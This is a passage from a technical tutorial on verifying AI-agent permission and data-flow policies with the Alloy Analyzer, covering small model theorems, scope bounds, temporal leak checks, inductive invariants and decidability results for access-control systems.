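Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues prove a general version of this observation in *On the Finite Model Property in Order-Sorted Logic*. Their theorem uses terms, which are expressions such as *a* or approver(*a*) that name an object and are built from constants and functions. If the Skolem functions and constants of a sentence generate only finitely many terms, and the sentence is true in some structure, then it is true in one where each signature has at most as many atoms as it has terms. The proof is similar to the earlier one, except that it keeps every object named by some term. Applying a function to a kept object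 always gives another kept object, because the result also has a term.

Nelson and colleagues allow one signature to be a subset of another and allow signatures to be empty, as Alloy does. Earlier work often left out these features. Empty signatures complicate the proof. Suppose the rules say that an agent or a human is in charge, and that there are no agents. A company with one human satisfies these rules. But giving names to both the agent and the human would imply that both exist, so the version with names has no model. Nelson and colleagues avoid this by dropping the "there is" statements that range over signatures left empty, which can only reduce the number of terms.

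Their main example has the form "for every *y*<sub>1</sub> in A there is an *x* in B such that for every *y*<sub>2</sub> in A, φ", where A is a subset of B. Let *n*<sub>A</sub> be the number of constants in A and *n*<sub>B</sub> the number declared only in B. The Skolem function maps A to B. Then:

- A has *n*<sub>A</sub> terms, since the function doesn't produce members of A.
- B has those same *n*<sub>A</sub> terms, its own *n*<sub>B</sub> constants, and the function's value for each of the *n*<sub>A</sub> terms, which makes 2*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>.

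If A is the set of agents and B is the set of principals (agents and people together), a policy of this form with three named agents and two named people never needs more than three agents and eight principals. If B is instead a subset of A, the function can be applied to its own results, and some sentences of this form have only infinite models. Without signatures, no algorithm can decide whether a sentence with this quantifier pattern has a model.

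`Mergeable` now has a bound as well. Its negation introduces two named bundles, a function from bundles to tools, and a function from bundles to resources. The bound is therefore two bundles and two resources, with the number of tools fixed at two. The counterexample with two bundles for two different calendars was exactly this size. Stating `Mergeable` as a fact would instead introduce a function from pairs of bundles to bundles, which generates new terms forever.

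### Calculating the bounds

Nelson and colleagues test whether a policy qualifies by drawing a graph of its signatures. The graph has an arrow from each signature to any signature that contains it, and arrows for functions. For example, there is an arrow from Agent to Human if some function takes an agent and returns a human. The policy qualifies if the graph has no cycles after signatures without terms are removed. The test takes time proportional to the length of the logical sentence being tested.

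Removing signatures without terms matters because a cycle generates no terms unless it has one to start from. If the company requires every agent to have an approver that is also an agent, but the negated assertion concerns only bundles, Agent has a cycle but no starting term. The smallest violation therefore contains no agents.

A second algorithm counts the terms. It starts with the constants, then counts the terms that use one function, then those with one function inside another, and so on, without having to write any of them out. The running time grows with the cube of the input's length. As an example, suppose the company gives each bundle in the repaired policy an agent as its owner, and each agent a human approver:

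```alloy
sig Human {}

sig Bundle {
  grants: Tool -> Resource,
  owner: one Agent
}

sig Agent {
  holds: set Bundle,
  denied: Tool -> Resource,
  approver: one Human
}
```

The arrows go from Bundle to Agent to Human, so there is no cycle. The table shows the number of terms for the same assertion as before.

| Signature | Constants | One function | Two functions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
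| Bundle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Resource | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent | 1 | 2 (the bundles' owners) | 0 | 3 |
| Human | 0 | 1 (the approver of *a*) | 2 (the owners' approvers) | 3 |

A check `for 3 but 2 Bundle, 2 Resource` is therefore conclusive. The bound is often larger than necessary. Here, *a* could own both bundles, so one agent and one human would be enough.

Bounds can also become too large to use. If every pair of agents needs a shared channel, every pair of channels needs a log, and every pair of logs needs an auditor, then the bounds for two agents are four channels, 16 logs and 256 auditors. Nelson and colleagues warn that the bound may be exponential in the length of the sentence, even though the bound is quick to compute.

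Alloy requires users to choose a scope. *Toward a More Complete Alloy* (2012), the conference version of the same work, aimed to spare them that choice where possible. Nelson and colleagues built a web tool that reads Alloy's notation, tests whether a specification qualifies and computes its bounds. They also use these bounds in Margrave, their tool for analyzing access-control and firewall policies. For a policy as small as this one, an author can count the terms by hand.

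### How hard the search is

Deciding whether a sentence of the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey form has a model is NEXPTIME-complete, as Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach (2017) state in *On the Combination of the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey Fragment with Simple Linear Integer Arithmetic*. Nelson and colleagues incorrectly call the problem EXPTIME-complete, citing a 1980 paper by Harry Lewis.

EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. NEXPTIME contains those for which a program can check a guessed answer in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. By the small model theorem, a program needs to guess only the tables of a structure with at most *n* + *c* objects and check that the sentence is true in it. The guess can be exponentially long because a table with *k* columns has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible rows even with only two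 objects.

This worst case needs tables with many columns or rules with many variables. The bundle policy's tables have at most three columns. At the conclusive scope of one agent, two bundles and two resources, they need only 24 variables, even with the extra table for delegation. For policies like this one, the complexity class matters little in practice.

### What breaks the theorem

Counting terms gives no bound on the scope when a property uses **transitive closure** to follow a chain of any length. Suppose an agent can read a confidential file because it has a grant on a folder six levels up. The violation depends on the five folders in between, but the formula has no terms for them, so the proof would delete them and break the chain. A fact that only forbids cycles doesn't cause this problem, because deleting folders can't create a cycle.

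Excluding transitive closure is a serious limitation in practice. Abadi, Rabinovich and Sagiv (2007), in *Decidable Fragments of Many-Sorted Logic*, found that the vast majority of Alloy's example models use it. Of the eight they looked at that don't, seven fit the broadest class of formulas they define, which is similar to that of Nelson and colleagues. A model fits this class only if its signatures can be numbered so that every function leads from higher-numbered signatures to a lower-numbered one, which rules out most cycles.

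Two rules that are harmless separately can together form a cycle of functions. "Every agent has a human approver" and "every human has an agent as assistant" lead from an agent *a* to its approver, to the approver's assistant, to that assistant's approver, and so on. One way to avoid a cycle is to split a signature. For example, if worker agents need a supervising agent and supervising agents need a human, a single Agent signature for both would have an arrow to itself. Declaring Worker and Supervisor separately gives arrows from Worker to Supervisor to Human, with no cycle.

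Some cycles are harmless, however. Suppose every agent has exactly one human approver, and every human on the company's list must approve at least one agent. This creates a function from agents to humans and another from humans to agents, so the policy fails Nelson and colleagues' test. But keeping a human and one agent she approves adds no new human, because she is that agent's only approver. Abadi and colleagues prove that patterns like this are safe if no other function produces humans. A railway model, one of the seven that fit their broadest class, has the same pattern because it defines occupied track segments as those with a train on them. But two of its functions produce segments, one for each train's current position and one for its next, so it needed a separate argument that the two never put different trains on the same segment.

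**Signature names used as predicates.** In Alloy, an author can write `x in Approver` to test whether an object belongs to a signature. This can hide a function. Suppose agents and approvers are two possibly overlapping sets of principals, and the rules include the following:

- Every agent has an approver, and no two agents share one.
- The company's owner is an approver but approves nobody.
- `Agent = Approver`, so every agent is an approver and every approver is an agent.

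The rules have only infinite models, although counting terms from the first two rules suggests that one object is enough. That count gives one approver, the owner, and no agents. But the last rule makes the owner an agent, so the owner needs an approver, that approver needs one too, and so on. None of these approvers can be a repeat, because no two agents share an approver and the owner approves nobody.

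Nelson and colleagues, who give an abstract version of this example, solve the problem by rewriting each such test before counting, so that "*x* is an approver" becomes "there is an approver equal to *x*". The last rule then gives one function from agents to approvers and another from approvers to agents, which reveals the cycle. The tests for Confidential and External in the bundle policy are safe because that policy has no functions.

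**Arithmetic.** Counting up to a fixed number is not a real obstacle, since "at least seven bundles" means that there are seven different bundles. The faulty repair that skipped agents with seven or more bundles shows how this works. Its rule is that every agent that can read confidential files either has the denials or holds at least seven bundles. The second possibility gives seven functions from agents to bundles, so the bound is 2 + 7 = 9 bundles, with one agent and two resources:

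```alloy
check {
  PartialRepair implies no a: Agent | bothPowers[a]
} for 3 but 9 Bundle, 5 Int
```

The check uses five bits because four can't represent the numbers 8 and 9. It finds the violation with seven bundles, which the check at the default scope missed. If it had found no violation, that would have proved that the property holds.

Horbach and colleagues report that the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey class becomes undecidable with the addition of linear arithmetic, which allows rules to add and compare numbers that have no fixed limit. They prove that the class stays decidable if the rules only compare numbers with fixed values, or state that one number is equal to, at most or at least another. A spending limit of $500 per purchase therefore keeps it decidable. Voigt and Weidenbach (2015) report in *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* that constraints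 on the difference between two numbers, such as a rule that a permission expires at most 30 days after the grant, already make the combination undecidable.

These results concern all the integers, so they don't make checks with the Alloy Analyzer's limited integers complete. But an Alloy model can use the idea behind the proof by Horbach and colleagues, who divide the integers into finitely many parts, treat all numbers in a part alike, and check one representative of each. If a policy requires approval above $500, forbids anything above $10,000, and makes no other use of amounts, the model can replace amounts with three signatures, one for each price range, and needs no integers.

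### When only part of the policy qualifies

A pass can be conclusive even if some rules fall outside the theorem. Adding a fact to a model can remove instances but never create one. A modeler can therefore delete the facts that fall outside the theorem, check the rest at its computed scope, and restore the deleted facts if the check passes. The result then holds for the full policy at every size. For example, the repaired bundle policy stays safe if the company adds a rule that every agent needs an agent approver, because the check passed without that rule. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive, because one of the deleted facts might exclude the counterexample.

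An unsatisfiable core identifies which facts to keep. For the repaired policy, the minimal core contained only the repair and the negated assertion. Only those two constraints and the declarations they rely on must meet the theorem's conditions. The scope must also be at least as large as their bound, or the core may be misleading, as it was for the original policy with a single bundle.

Bounds can also apply to some signatures and not others. Nelson and colleagues describe a result by Fontaine and Gribomont that if a sentence contains only "for every" quantifiers and no function produces objects of a certain kind, a structure satisfying the sentence never needs more objects of that kind than there are constants for it, regardless of the other kinds. Suppose an assertion depends on agents approving one another, but its violation involves two bundles and two resources, with no functions that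 produce either. A scope of two for each is then enough for any number of agents. The model's author can use the available computing time to raise the scope for agents, which is the only one that still requires judgment.

Momtahan (2005), in *Towards a small model theorem for data independent systems in Alloy*, also calculates a threshold for some signatures while the user chooses the scope for the rest. The theorem covers data-independent types, whose values a system can only input, output, copy and test for equality. Session identifiers are a typical example, since a monitor might store them and later test whether two calls share one, but has no reason to add or sort them. Momtahan computes the threshold for such a type from the scopes of the other signatures. If the search finds no counterexample at that threshold, raising the scope for that type will not produce one.

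Momtahan's guarantee is narrower than that of Nelson and colleagues, who can bound every signature at once. If an administrator checks a policy with five agents and the threshold number of session identifiers, the result covers any number of sessions but only five agents. Momtahan's conditions also usually exclude a "there is" inside more than one "for every", such as a rule that every two agents have a human who supervises both. Nelson and colleagues' theorem allows this rule, and with three named agents it would give a bound of nine humans, one for each ordered pair of agents, including pairs of an agent with itself. Nelson and colleagues add that the two sets of conditions are not directly comparable, so a policy that fails their test may still be worth checking against Momtahan's.

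## Delegation chains, sequences of calls and growing systems

Delegation chains and sequences of calls have no natural maximum length. When a violation can involve any number of delegations or calls, counting the terms in a formula no longer gives a sufficient scope. An author can still verify some of these properties for every length, usually by checking a single delegation or call and showing that the property then holds for the whole chain or sequence.

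### A delegation limit that is off by one

Suppose a company allows at most four delegations in a row. Four delegations involve five agents, so the monitor should stop the fifth agent from delegating any further. The developer writes "more than four" where the rule should be "four or more":

```alloy
sig Agent { delegates: set Agent }

fact Chains {
  no a: Agent | a in a.^delegates
  all a: Agent | lone delegates.a
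}

fun above [a: Agent]: set Agent { (^delegates).a }

pred DepthRule {
  all a: Agent | #above[a] > 4 implies no a.delegates
}

check {
  DepthRule implies all a: Agent | #above[a] <= 4
} for 6
```

The facts rule out cycles and let each agent receive its task from at most one other agent. The function `above` returns the agents earlier in the chain. An agent with four above it passes the faulty test and delegates to an agent with five above it. This counterexample requires six agents, so the check fails at a scope of six but passes at five. In general, breaking a limit of *k* delegations requires *k* + 1 delegations and *k* + 2 agents.

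After the developer changes `> 4` to `>= 4`, the check passes at a scope of six. This proves that the limit holds for any number of agents, even though the model uses transitive closure. If a longer chain broke the limit, one of its agents would have exactly five others above it. Deleting every agent except those six would leave each of them with the same agents above it, so the rule would still hold and the limit would still be broken. Any violation therefore contains one with six agents, which the check would have found.

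The argument assumes that no agent appears twice in a chain. Two agents that hand a task back and forth can make five delegations, but the Alloy fact forbidding cycles would exclude this case from the analysis. When agents can repeat, the atoms should be tasks, each linked to the agent that performs it, and a scope of six tasks exposes the error.

### Permissions that shrink at every step

Another common rule is that no delegate gains power: however long the chain, its last agent can do nothing that the first could not. Checking this directly with `^delegates` covers chains of at most four delegations at a scope of five, and a longer chain could still break the rule. The author can check two simpler statements instead:

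```alloy
sig Permission {}

sig Agent {
  delegates: set Agent,
  powers: set Permission
}

pred shrinks [a, b: Agent] { b.powers in a.powers }

check { all a: Agent, b: a.delegates | shrinks[a, b] }
  for 3 but 1 Permission

check {
  all a, b, c: Agent |
    (shrinks[a, b] and shrinks[b, c]) implies shrinks[a, c]
} for 3 but 1 Permission
```

Each `Permission` atom stands for one tool-resource pair. The first check asks whether a single delegation ever adds a permission. The answer depends on the company's rules for what a delegate receives, which the model includes as facts. The second check asks whether shrinking is transitive. A violation would consist of three agents and one permission that the third has and the first lacks. Because the formula contains no functions or closure, a scope of three agents and one permission is enough to verify the property for systems of every size.

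Induction extends the two checks to chains of any length. The first check covers a chain of one delegation. If every chain of *n* delegations shrinks permissions, then applying the second check to the first, next-to-last and last agents of a chain of *n* + 1 shows that it does too. Alloy does not carry out this argument, but a person needs to make it only once.

Transitivity is obvious for subsets, but not for looser rules. Suppose a delegate may have one permission that its delegator lacks, so that a travel agent can use a booking tool. The predicate becomes `lone b.powers - a.powers`. The second check then fails with three agents and two permissions, because each delegation can add one. After five delegations, the last agent may have five permissions that the first lacks. With only one `Permission` atom this check would pass, so the scope has to change along with the rule.

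The first check can fail when an agent works for two other agents. If it receives all the permissions that both pass on, it has more power than either of them, the same problem as with the two bundles. The company can avoid this by attaching permissions to each delegated task instead of to the agent.

Permissions also change over time. If an administrator takes a permission away from the first agent after that agent has delegated it, the second agent may still have it. The model needs states and steps to express this.

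### Four calls that leak a file

Before Alloy 6, users modeled states and their order with ordinary signatures. *Designing Software with Complex Configurations* (2024) calls this style burdensome and error-prone, and notes that it supported only bounded checks. The designers' alternative was Electrum, which combined Alloy 5 with Leslie Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions and later became Alloy 6.

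The repaired bundle policy guarantees that no single agent can both read confidential data and send it out, but two agents can still do so together:

1. The first agent reads a private file.
2. It copies the contents to a shared note.
3. The second agent reads the note.
4. It sends the contents to an outside address.

The following model tracks where the private data has gone:

```alloy
sig Place {}
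one sig Files, Outside extends Place {}

sig Agent { reads, writes: set Place }

fact EachAgentSafe {
  no a: Agent | Files in a.reads and Outside in a.writes
}

var sig Tainted in Place {}
var sig Informed in Agent {}

pred start { Tainted = Files and no Informed }

pred read [a: Agent, p: Place] {
  p in a.reads
  Informed' = (p in Tainted implies Informed + a else Informed)
  Tainted' = Tainted
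}

pred write [a: Agent, p: Place] {
  p in a.writes
  Tainted' = (a in Informed implies Tainted + p else Tainted)
  Informed' = Informed
}

pred wait { Tainted' = Tainted and Informed' = Informed }

pred step {
  wait or (some a: Agent, p: Place | read[a, p] or write[a, p])
}

check {
  (start and always step) implies
    always Outside not in Tainted
} for 3 but 5 steps
```

The keyword `var` marks a set that can change. `Tainted` contains the places where the private data is, and `Informed` contains the agents that have read it. A prime, as in `Tainted'`, gives the value in the next state. Each action also has to specify which sets stay the same because, as Practical Alloy's *Behavioral modeling* explains, a set that an action does not mention can change freely. Without the last line of `read`, for example, the Analyzer could add the outside world to `Tainted` during a harmless read.

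`always` requires a condition to hold now and in every later state, `eventually` in some state from now on, and `after` in the next one. Other operators look back: `once` means that something was true at some point up to now, and `historically` that it was true throughout. Given a predicate `approve` for a person's approval, an author could require one before every external send:

```alloy
all a: Agent | always (write[a, Outside] implies once approve[a])
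```

The `always` is essential here because Alloy evaluates a formula in the first state. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer* points out that past operators therefore make sense only inside future operators.

In a model with changing state, an instance is a trace, an infinite sequence of states. The Analyzer represents it as a finite sequence whose last state loops back to itself or to an earlier state. The action `wait` changes nothing, so repeating it lets a trace continue forever after a session has ended.

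The number of steps is a separate bound, ten by default, and it includes the loop. The leak takes four calls and passes through five states, and the loop adds a fifth transition. The check therefore finds the leak with `5 steps` but misses it with `4 steps`. The Analyzer tries short traces first, so it returns the shortest possible counterexample.

Each additional agent in the relay adds two calls if a separate note connects it to the previous agent. Five agents with four notes make ten calls and pass through eleven states, so a check with the default of ten steps misses the leak, even if the scope allows enough agents and notes.

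In this model the author can calculate how many steps are enough to find a leak if one exists. `Tainted` and `Informed` only grow, and no action requires anything to be absent from them, so each call in the shortest leak adds an agent or a place. With *n* agents and *p* places, that leak has at most *n* + *p* − 1 calls, because `Files` is tainted from the start. The loop adds one step, so *n* + *p* steps are enough, which is six for three agents and three places.

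### Limits on the number of calls

Breaking a limit of *k* sends takes *k* + 1 sends. Suppose a policy allows an agent to send 20 emails per session, but nothing in the model enforces the limit. The violation takes 21 sends and 22 steps, so a check with the default number of steps passes. If the agent must also request approval before each email, the violation takes 42 calls and 43 steps. If the model counts emails with integers, it also needs six-bit integers, because five-bit integers only go up to 15.

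If the limit is only a cutoff, the model can use 2 instead of 20, as with the seven bundles, and three sends are then enough to violate it.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules a monitor can enforce on agents and which ones an algorithm can analyze. One example is a daily cap on the money an agent may transfer to any one recipient. The counters in such a policy only go up, and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers. Ray proves that, under these conditions, an algorithm can decide whether a forbidden state is reachable. The algorithm can treat all values above a counter's cap as one, because they have the same effect. It can also follow a single recipient and ignore the rest, because each recipient has a separate counter.

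The result does not extend to arbitrary counters. Two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero are enough to simulate any computer program, which makes the question undecidable. A policy with several budgets that refunds can replenish may therefore be much harder to analyze than one with quotas that only fill up.

A bound can also be too short for an important action to happen. *Improvements to Transitive-Closure-based Model Checking in Alloy* (Farheen, 2018) addresses this in models where the states are atoms with a scope. Farheen adds constraints that force an instance to contain interesting behavior, and uses them to derive a scope that covers a significant part of the system. In Alloy 6, a modeler can do something similar with a `run` command that requires every kind of call to happen `eventually`. If the command finds no trace, the number of steps is probably too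 small for the checks as well.

### Removing the bound on steps

Writing `1.. steps` removes the limit on trace length. The user must first install NuSMV or nuXmv, model checkers that do not come with Alloy, and select one as the solver. According to Macedo and colleagues, their engine expands quantifiers and relations over the available atoms, and the model checker then handles time. The search must end in theory, because finitely many atoms give finitely many states, but in practice it may take too long or run out of memory. Alloy's guidance is to use unbounded checks on small models, after bounded checks have stopped finding counterexamples.

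The alternative is an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every single step. It needs a policy that is safe, so the administrator first repairs the leak through the shared note. She labels some places as confidential and lets any agent that can read a confidential place write only to confidential places:

```alloy
sig Confidential in Place {}

fact Labels {
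  Files in Confidential and Outside not in Confidential
  all a: Agent | some a.reads & Confidential implies
    a.writes in Confidential
}

pred inv {
  Tainted in Confidential and Informed.writes in Confidential
}

check { start implies inv } for 4 but 2 Agent, 1 steps

check { (inv and step) implies after inv }
  for 4 but 2 Agent, 2 steps
```

The invariant has two parts: the private data is only in confidential places, and every agent that has read it can write only to confidential places. The first check is whether the invariant holds in the initial state, and the second is whether it still holds after one call from any state that satisfies it. Both checks pass. Since `Outside` is not confidential, the data never gets there, however many calls the agents make.

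This method requires `start` and `step` to be predicates, as they are here. If they were facts, the Analyzer would consider only complete sessions that begin in the initial state, and the second check would miss most of the states it should cover.

Practical Alloy's *Inductive invariants* compares the two methods on a file-sharing design with a scope of ten. The check with `1.. steps` took a couple of minutes, and the inductive check took less than a second.

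Finding the invariant is the difficult part. The obvious candidate, `Outside not in Tainted`, is true in every state that a session can reach, but it is not inductive. The Analyzer finds a state in which the data is still inside but an agent that can write to `Outside` has already read it, so the next call can move the data outside. No session reaches that state under the new rule, so this counterexample is not a leak. To exclude the state, `inv` also restricts what informed agents can write.

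### Removing the bound on agents as well

Both methods cover any number of steps, but the scope still limits the number of agents and places, even when a model lets new agents appear during a session. A reply in *Questions about Electrum*, a discussion on the Alloy forum, explains that if a signature that can change has a scope of *N*, its members at each step come from the same *N* atoms. A model in which agents create subagents therefore runs out of new agents once it has used all *N* atoms, however many steps the command allows.

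An inductive invariant can remove this limit too, because each check covers a single step instead of a chain of calls. The author can treat `Tainted` and `Tainted'` as two separate tables and count terms as they would for a policy without time. In the single-call check, a violation involves at most two agents (the one that makes the call and one that breaks the invariant afterwards) and four places (the one in the call, one that breaks the invariant, `Files` and `Outside`). No rule requires anything else to exist. The scope in the commands above was therefore conclusive, and the policy is safe for any number of agents, places and calls.

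| Check of the labeled policy | Steps covered | Agents and places covered |
|---|---|---|
| `for 3 but 5 steps` | up to 5 | up to 3 of each |
| `for 3 but 1.. steps` | any number | up to 3 of each |
| Invariant, at a scope below the calculated bound | any number | up to the scope |
| Invariant, at the calculated bound | any number | any number |

Ivy, a verification tool for systems with unlimited numbers of objects, is built around this approach. It keeps the formulas for each inductive check within a decidable fragment of logic, such as the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey form, so its solver can decide the check for systems of every size without a scope. If an invariant is not inductive, Ivy displays a state that satisfies it and a step that breaks it. If the user judges that the state is impossible, she picks out the feature that makes it so, and Ivy helps her write an additional condition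 that excludes that feature.

These fragments exclude transitive closure, so a model of delegation has to store chains in a table, here called `above`, that records who is above whom. When agent *a* delegates to a new agent *b*, the update records that *a* and everyone above *a* are above *b*. The invariant is that if *x* is above *y*, then *y* has no permission that *x* lacks. This invariant uses only "for every", and checking that one delegation preserves it covers chains of every length.

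Researchers have also looked for ways to avoid writing invariants by hand. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies two classes of formula for which one can calculate bounds on trace length and the number of objects. One class uses only single-column tables and the other only two variables, with further restrictions on the temporal operators. The bound on length can be doubly exponential. For example, a bound of 2<sup>2<sup>5</sup></sup> for a formula of length 5 would be about four billion steps. In *Sound Verification Procedures for Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021), Peyras, Bodeveix and colleagues instead transform typical specifications into decidable fragments, so that proving the transformed version also proves the original.

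### Properties about what eventually happens

The properties so far are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite sequence of calls is enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request for approval gets an answer. No finite sequence violates it, since the answer could still come later. A counterexample has to be an infinite trace, which Alloy represents as a loop in which the answer never comes.

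The first counterexample is often uninteresting. Practical Alloy checks that a deleted file eventually disappears if nobody restores it, and the Analyzer finds a trace in which the system waits forever. To exclude such traces, Practical Alloy adds the fairness assumption `always eventually empty`, which means that the trash is emptied again and again. For the approval requests, the modeler would have to assume that a person keeps answering them. The check cannot show whether that assumption is realistic.

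Finite scopes work less well for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, than for safety properties. A safety violation takes finitely many calls and involves finitely many objects, so some scope is large enough to contain it. But suppose an agent may always create another subagent instead of finishing its task, and the property is that the task eventually ends. With unlimited subagents, the property is false because the agent can keep creating them forever. In any finite scope, the agent runs out of subagents. If the model assumes that the agent never stops working and that subagents are never deleted, the agent must then finish the task, so the check passes however large the scope is.

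An invariant is not enough to prove such a property either. The usual proof also needs a quantity, such as the number of unfinished subtasks, that keeps decreasing until the desired event happens.

A reference monitor may also be unable to enforce the property. Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the monitor has allowed a payment, it can't reverse it or force the agent to send the confirmation. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Ray proves that a monitor that decides before each call, and never interferes with an agent that follows the rules, can enforce only safety properties. A company can often replace the rule with a deadline. If an agent may make at most three other calls between a payment and its confirmation, the monitor can block the fourth, and a bounded check can find violations.

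### Secrecy that depends on two runs

Some leaks can be detected only by comparing two sessions. Suppose an agent reads whether the company is planning layoffs and sends a newsletter to outside subscribers only if no layoffs are planned. The newsletter never mentions layoffs, but subscribers who don't receive it can infer that layoffs are planned. The `Tainted` set would not reveal this leak, because the agent taints nothing when it doesn't send the newsletter. Noninterference excludes such leaks by requiring that what outsiders observe does not depend on the secret.

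Alloy can check a simple version if one model contains two copies of the changing sets. The copies start with different secrets and receive the same public inputs, and the assertion is that outsiders see the same thing in both. This works if the inputs determine what the agent does. But a model of an AI agent normally lets it choose any permitted call, so the copies may differ just because the agent chose different calls. The Analyzer then reports a false alarm.

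The property therefore has to be weaker, requiring only that for every session with one secret, some session with the other secret looks the same from outside. A counterexample is now a session that no session with the other secret matches. An ordinary check searches for one trace, or one pair of traces, but this one would have to find a trace and then rule out every possible match for it.

Researchers have developed logics for comparing runs in this way. In *Towards Verifying Security Policies for Infinite-state Systems*, Peyras, Gharbi and Baarir note that existing methods such as HyperLTL are limited to models with finitely many states, and they illustrate HyperFOLTL, a version for systems with infinitely many.

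Secrecy is even harder to check when the policy allows exceptions, as when a company wants private data to leave only through a tool that redacts it. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) proves that for some definitions of secrecy that allow such intermediaries, no algorithm can decide whether a system is secure, even for one fixed policy with four parties.

### When agents can create agents and files

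The best-known limit on checking permissions comes from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976). The paper describes a system as a table with a row for every subject, such as a running program, and a column for every object, including files and the subjects themselves. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command creates a file and makes the calling program its owner, and a second lets an owner give other subjects the right to read the file. AI agents that create subagents and files and pass on permissions fit the same description.

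A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. They do this by building a computer out of permissions:

1. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
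2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. One subject also has a right that marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command, or two, that test for these rights and change them. If the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, the command creates another subject.
4. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

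The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. So no algorithm can calculate a sufficient scope for every policy either. If one could, a program could search the finitely many states within that scope and decide whether a right can leak.

If a right can leak, a search that keeps increasing its limits will still find the leak, because some finite sequence of commands produces it. If there is no leak, the search may go on forever. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristic methods that direct such a search towards commands that could lead to the right in question.

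The problem becomes decidable if the system can't create anything, because there are then finitely many possible tables, as in an Alloy model with a fixed scope. Harrison and colleagues show that it is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

The problem is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command can then create an object or give it rights, but not both, so all new objects start out alike and one new subject can stand in for all of them. Harrison and colleagues calculate that, with *g* kinds of rights and with *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, the shortest sequence leading to a leak has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. For 3 kinds of rights, 5 subjects and 20 objects, this is 379 commands.

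Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in that proof. It assumes that deletions can be ignored, but under the original definition, a right also counts as leaked if a subject loses it and gets it back. Their corrected bound for the same example is 496. They argue that a better definition would count only rights missing at the start, and under that definition the original proof works.

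Harrison and colleagues themselves call systems with one operation per command "not terribly realistic". Creating a file and making someone its owner, for example, takes two operations. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) use the same restriction for Next Generation Access Control, a current American standard, and assume that commands can add users, resources and attributes only from a finite pool. Deciding whether such a system is safe is coNP-complete. A sequence of commands that creates unwanted access is easy to check once found, but there is probably no fast method for confirming that none exists.

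Tan and colleagues give an algorithm that is much faster than trying every combination of links, but it is slowed by rules about incompatible roles, such as a rule that nobody may both prepare and authorize paychecks. In the worst case, the number of combinations to consider grows as about 1.45<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* possible links, compared with 2<sup>*n*</sup> when trying them all. For 30 links, that is about 70,000 instead of a billion.

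Some designs allow subjects to create objects and are still easy to analyze. Computer Security's *Foundational Results* describes one, the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, also in 1976. The time needed to decide whether a take-grant system is secure grows only in proportion to the system's size. A few fixed rules govern how subjects create objects and pass on rights, and administrators can't add their own commands.

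Undecidability also does not rule out proving that a particular policy is safe, as Harrison and colleagues point out, and the labeled policy is an example. Suppose agents may create any number of subagents, each subagent receives only permissions that its creator has, and the creator may include anything it has read in the subagent's instructions. If the subagent can read a confidential place, so can its creator. The creator may therefore write only to confidential places, and so may the subagent, because its write permissions are among its creator's. If the subagent gets the secret from its instructions, its creator already had the secret, so the invariant limits both of them in the same way. Creating a subagent thus preserves both the rule about labels and the invariant, and the private data stays inside however many subagents there are.

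## Results on agent policies and on earlier permission systems

Few people have published Alloy checks of AI agents' permissions, and those checks are much simpler than a proof that covers any number of subagents. Most of the evidence that model finding catches real errors in permission rules comes from older systems, such as firewalls and phones.

### A calendar agent with three tools

Doshi and colleagues modeled an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address.

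To work out what could go wrong, Doshi and colleagues adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method common in aviation. They listed the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and how the agent could cause its loss. For example, the user values privacy, and the other attendees value hearing about changes in time. This led to two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only an event's essential details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorizes it.
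- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

No tool can check requirements that use words like "essential" and "promptly", so they turned each requirement into a more precise rule. Under the first rule, an event's details are private from anyone not attending it, anything derived from private information is private from at least the same people, and an email must leave out whatever is private from its recipient. This rule would have stopped the email that told colleagues about the medical appointment. The second rule requires one email to every attendee directly after each update.

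The second rule still needs interpretation. If an event has three attendees, only one of the three emails can directly follow the update. A workable version is that, after the update, the agent may make no other call until it has sent all three emails.

The rules depend on the labels that MCP servers would supply. These would state at least what each tool can do (read, write or execute), whether data is confidential, and whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. A component outside the agent would then sort the agent's actions into four tiers:

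| Tier | What happens | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The action is denied | Private data flows into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | The action is required | One email per attendee after each update |
| Allowlist | The action needs no confirmation | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | The user decides | An email includes private information |

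The mustlist is the hardest tier to enforce, since a monitor can block calls but can't force the agent to make one.

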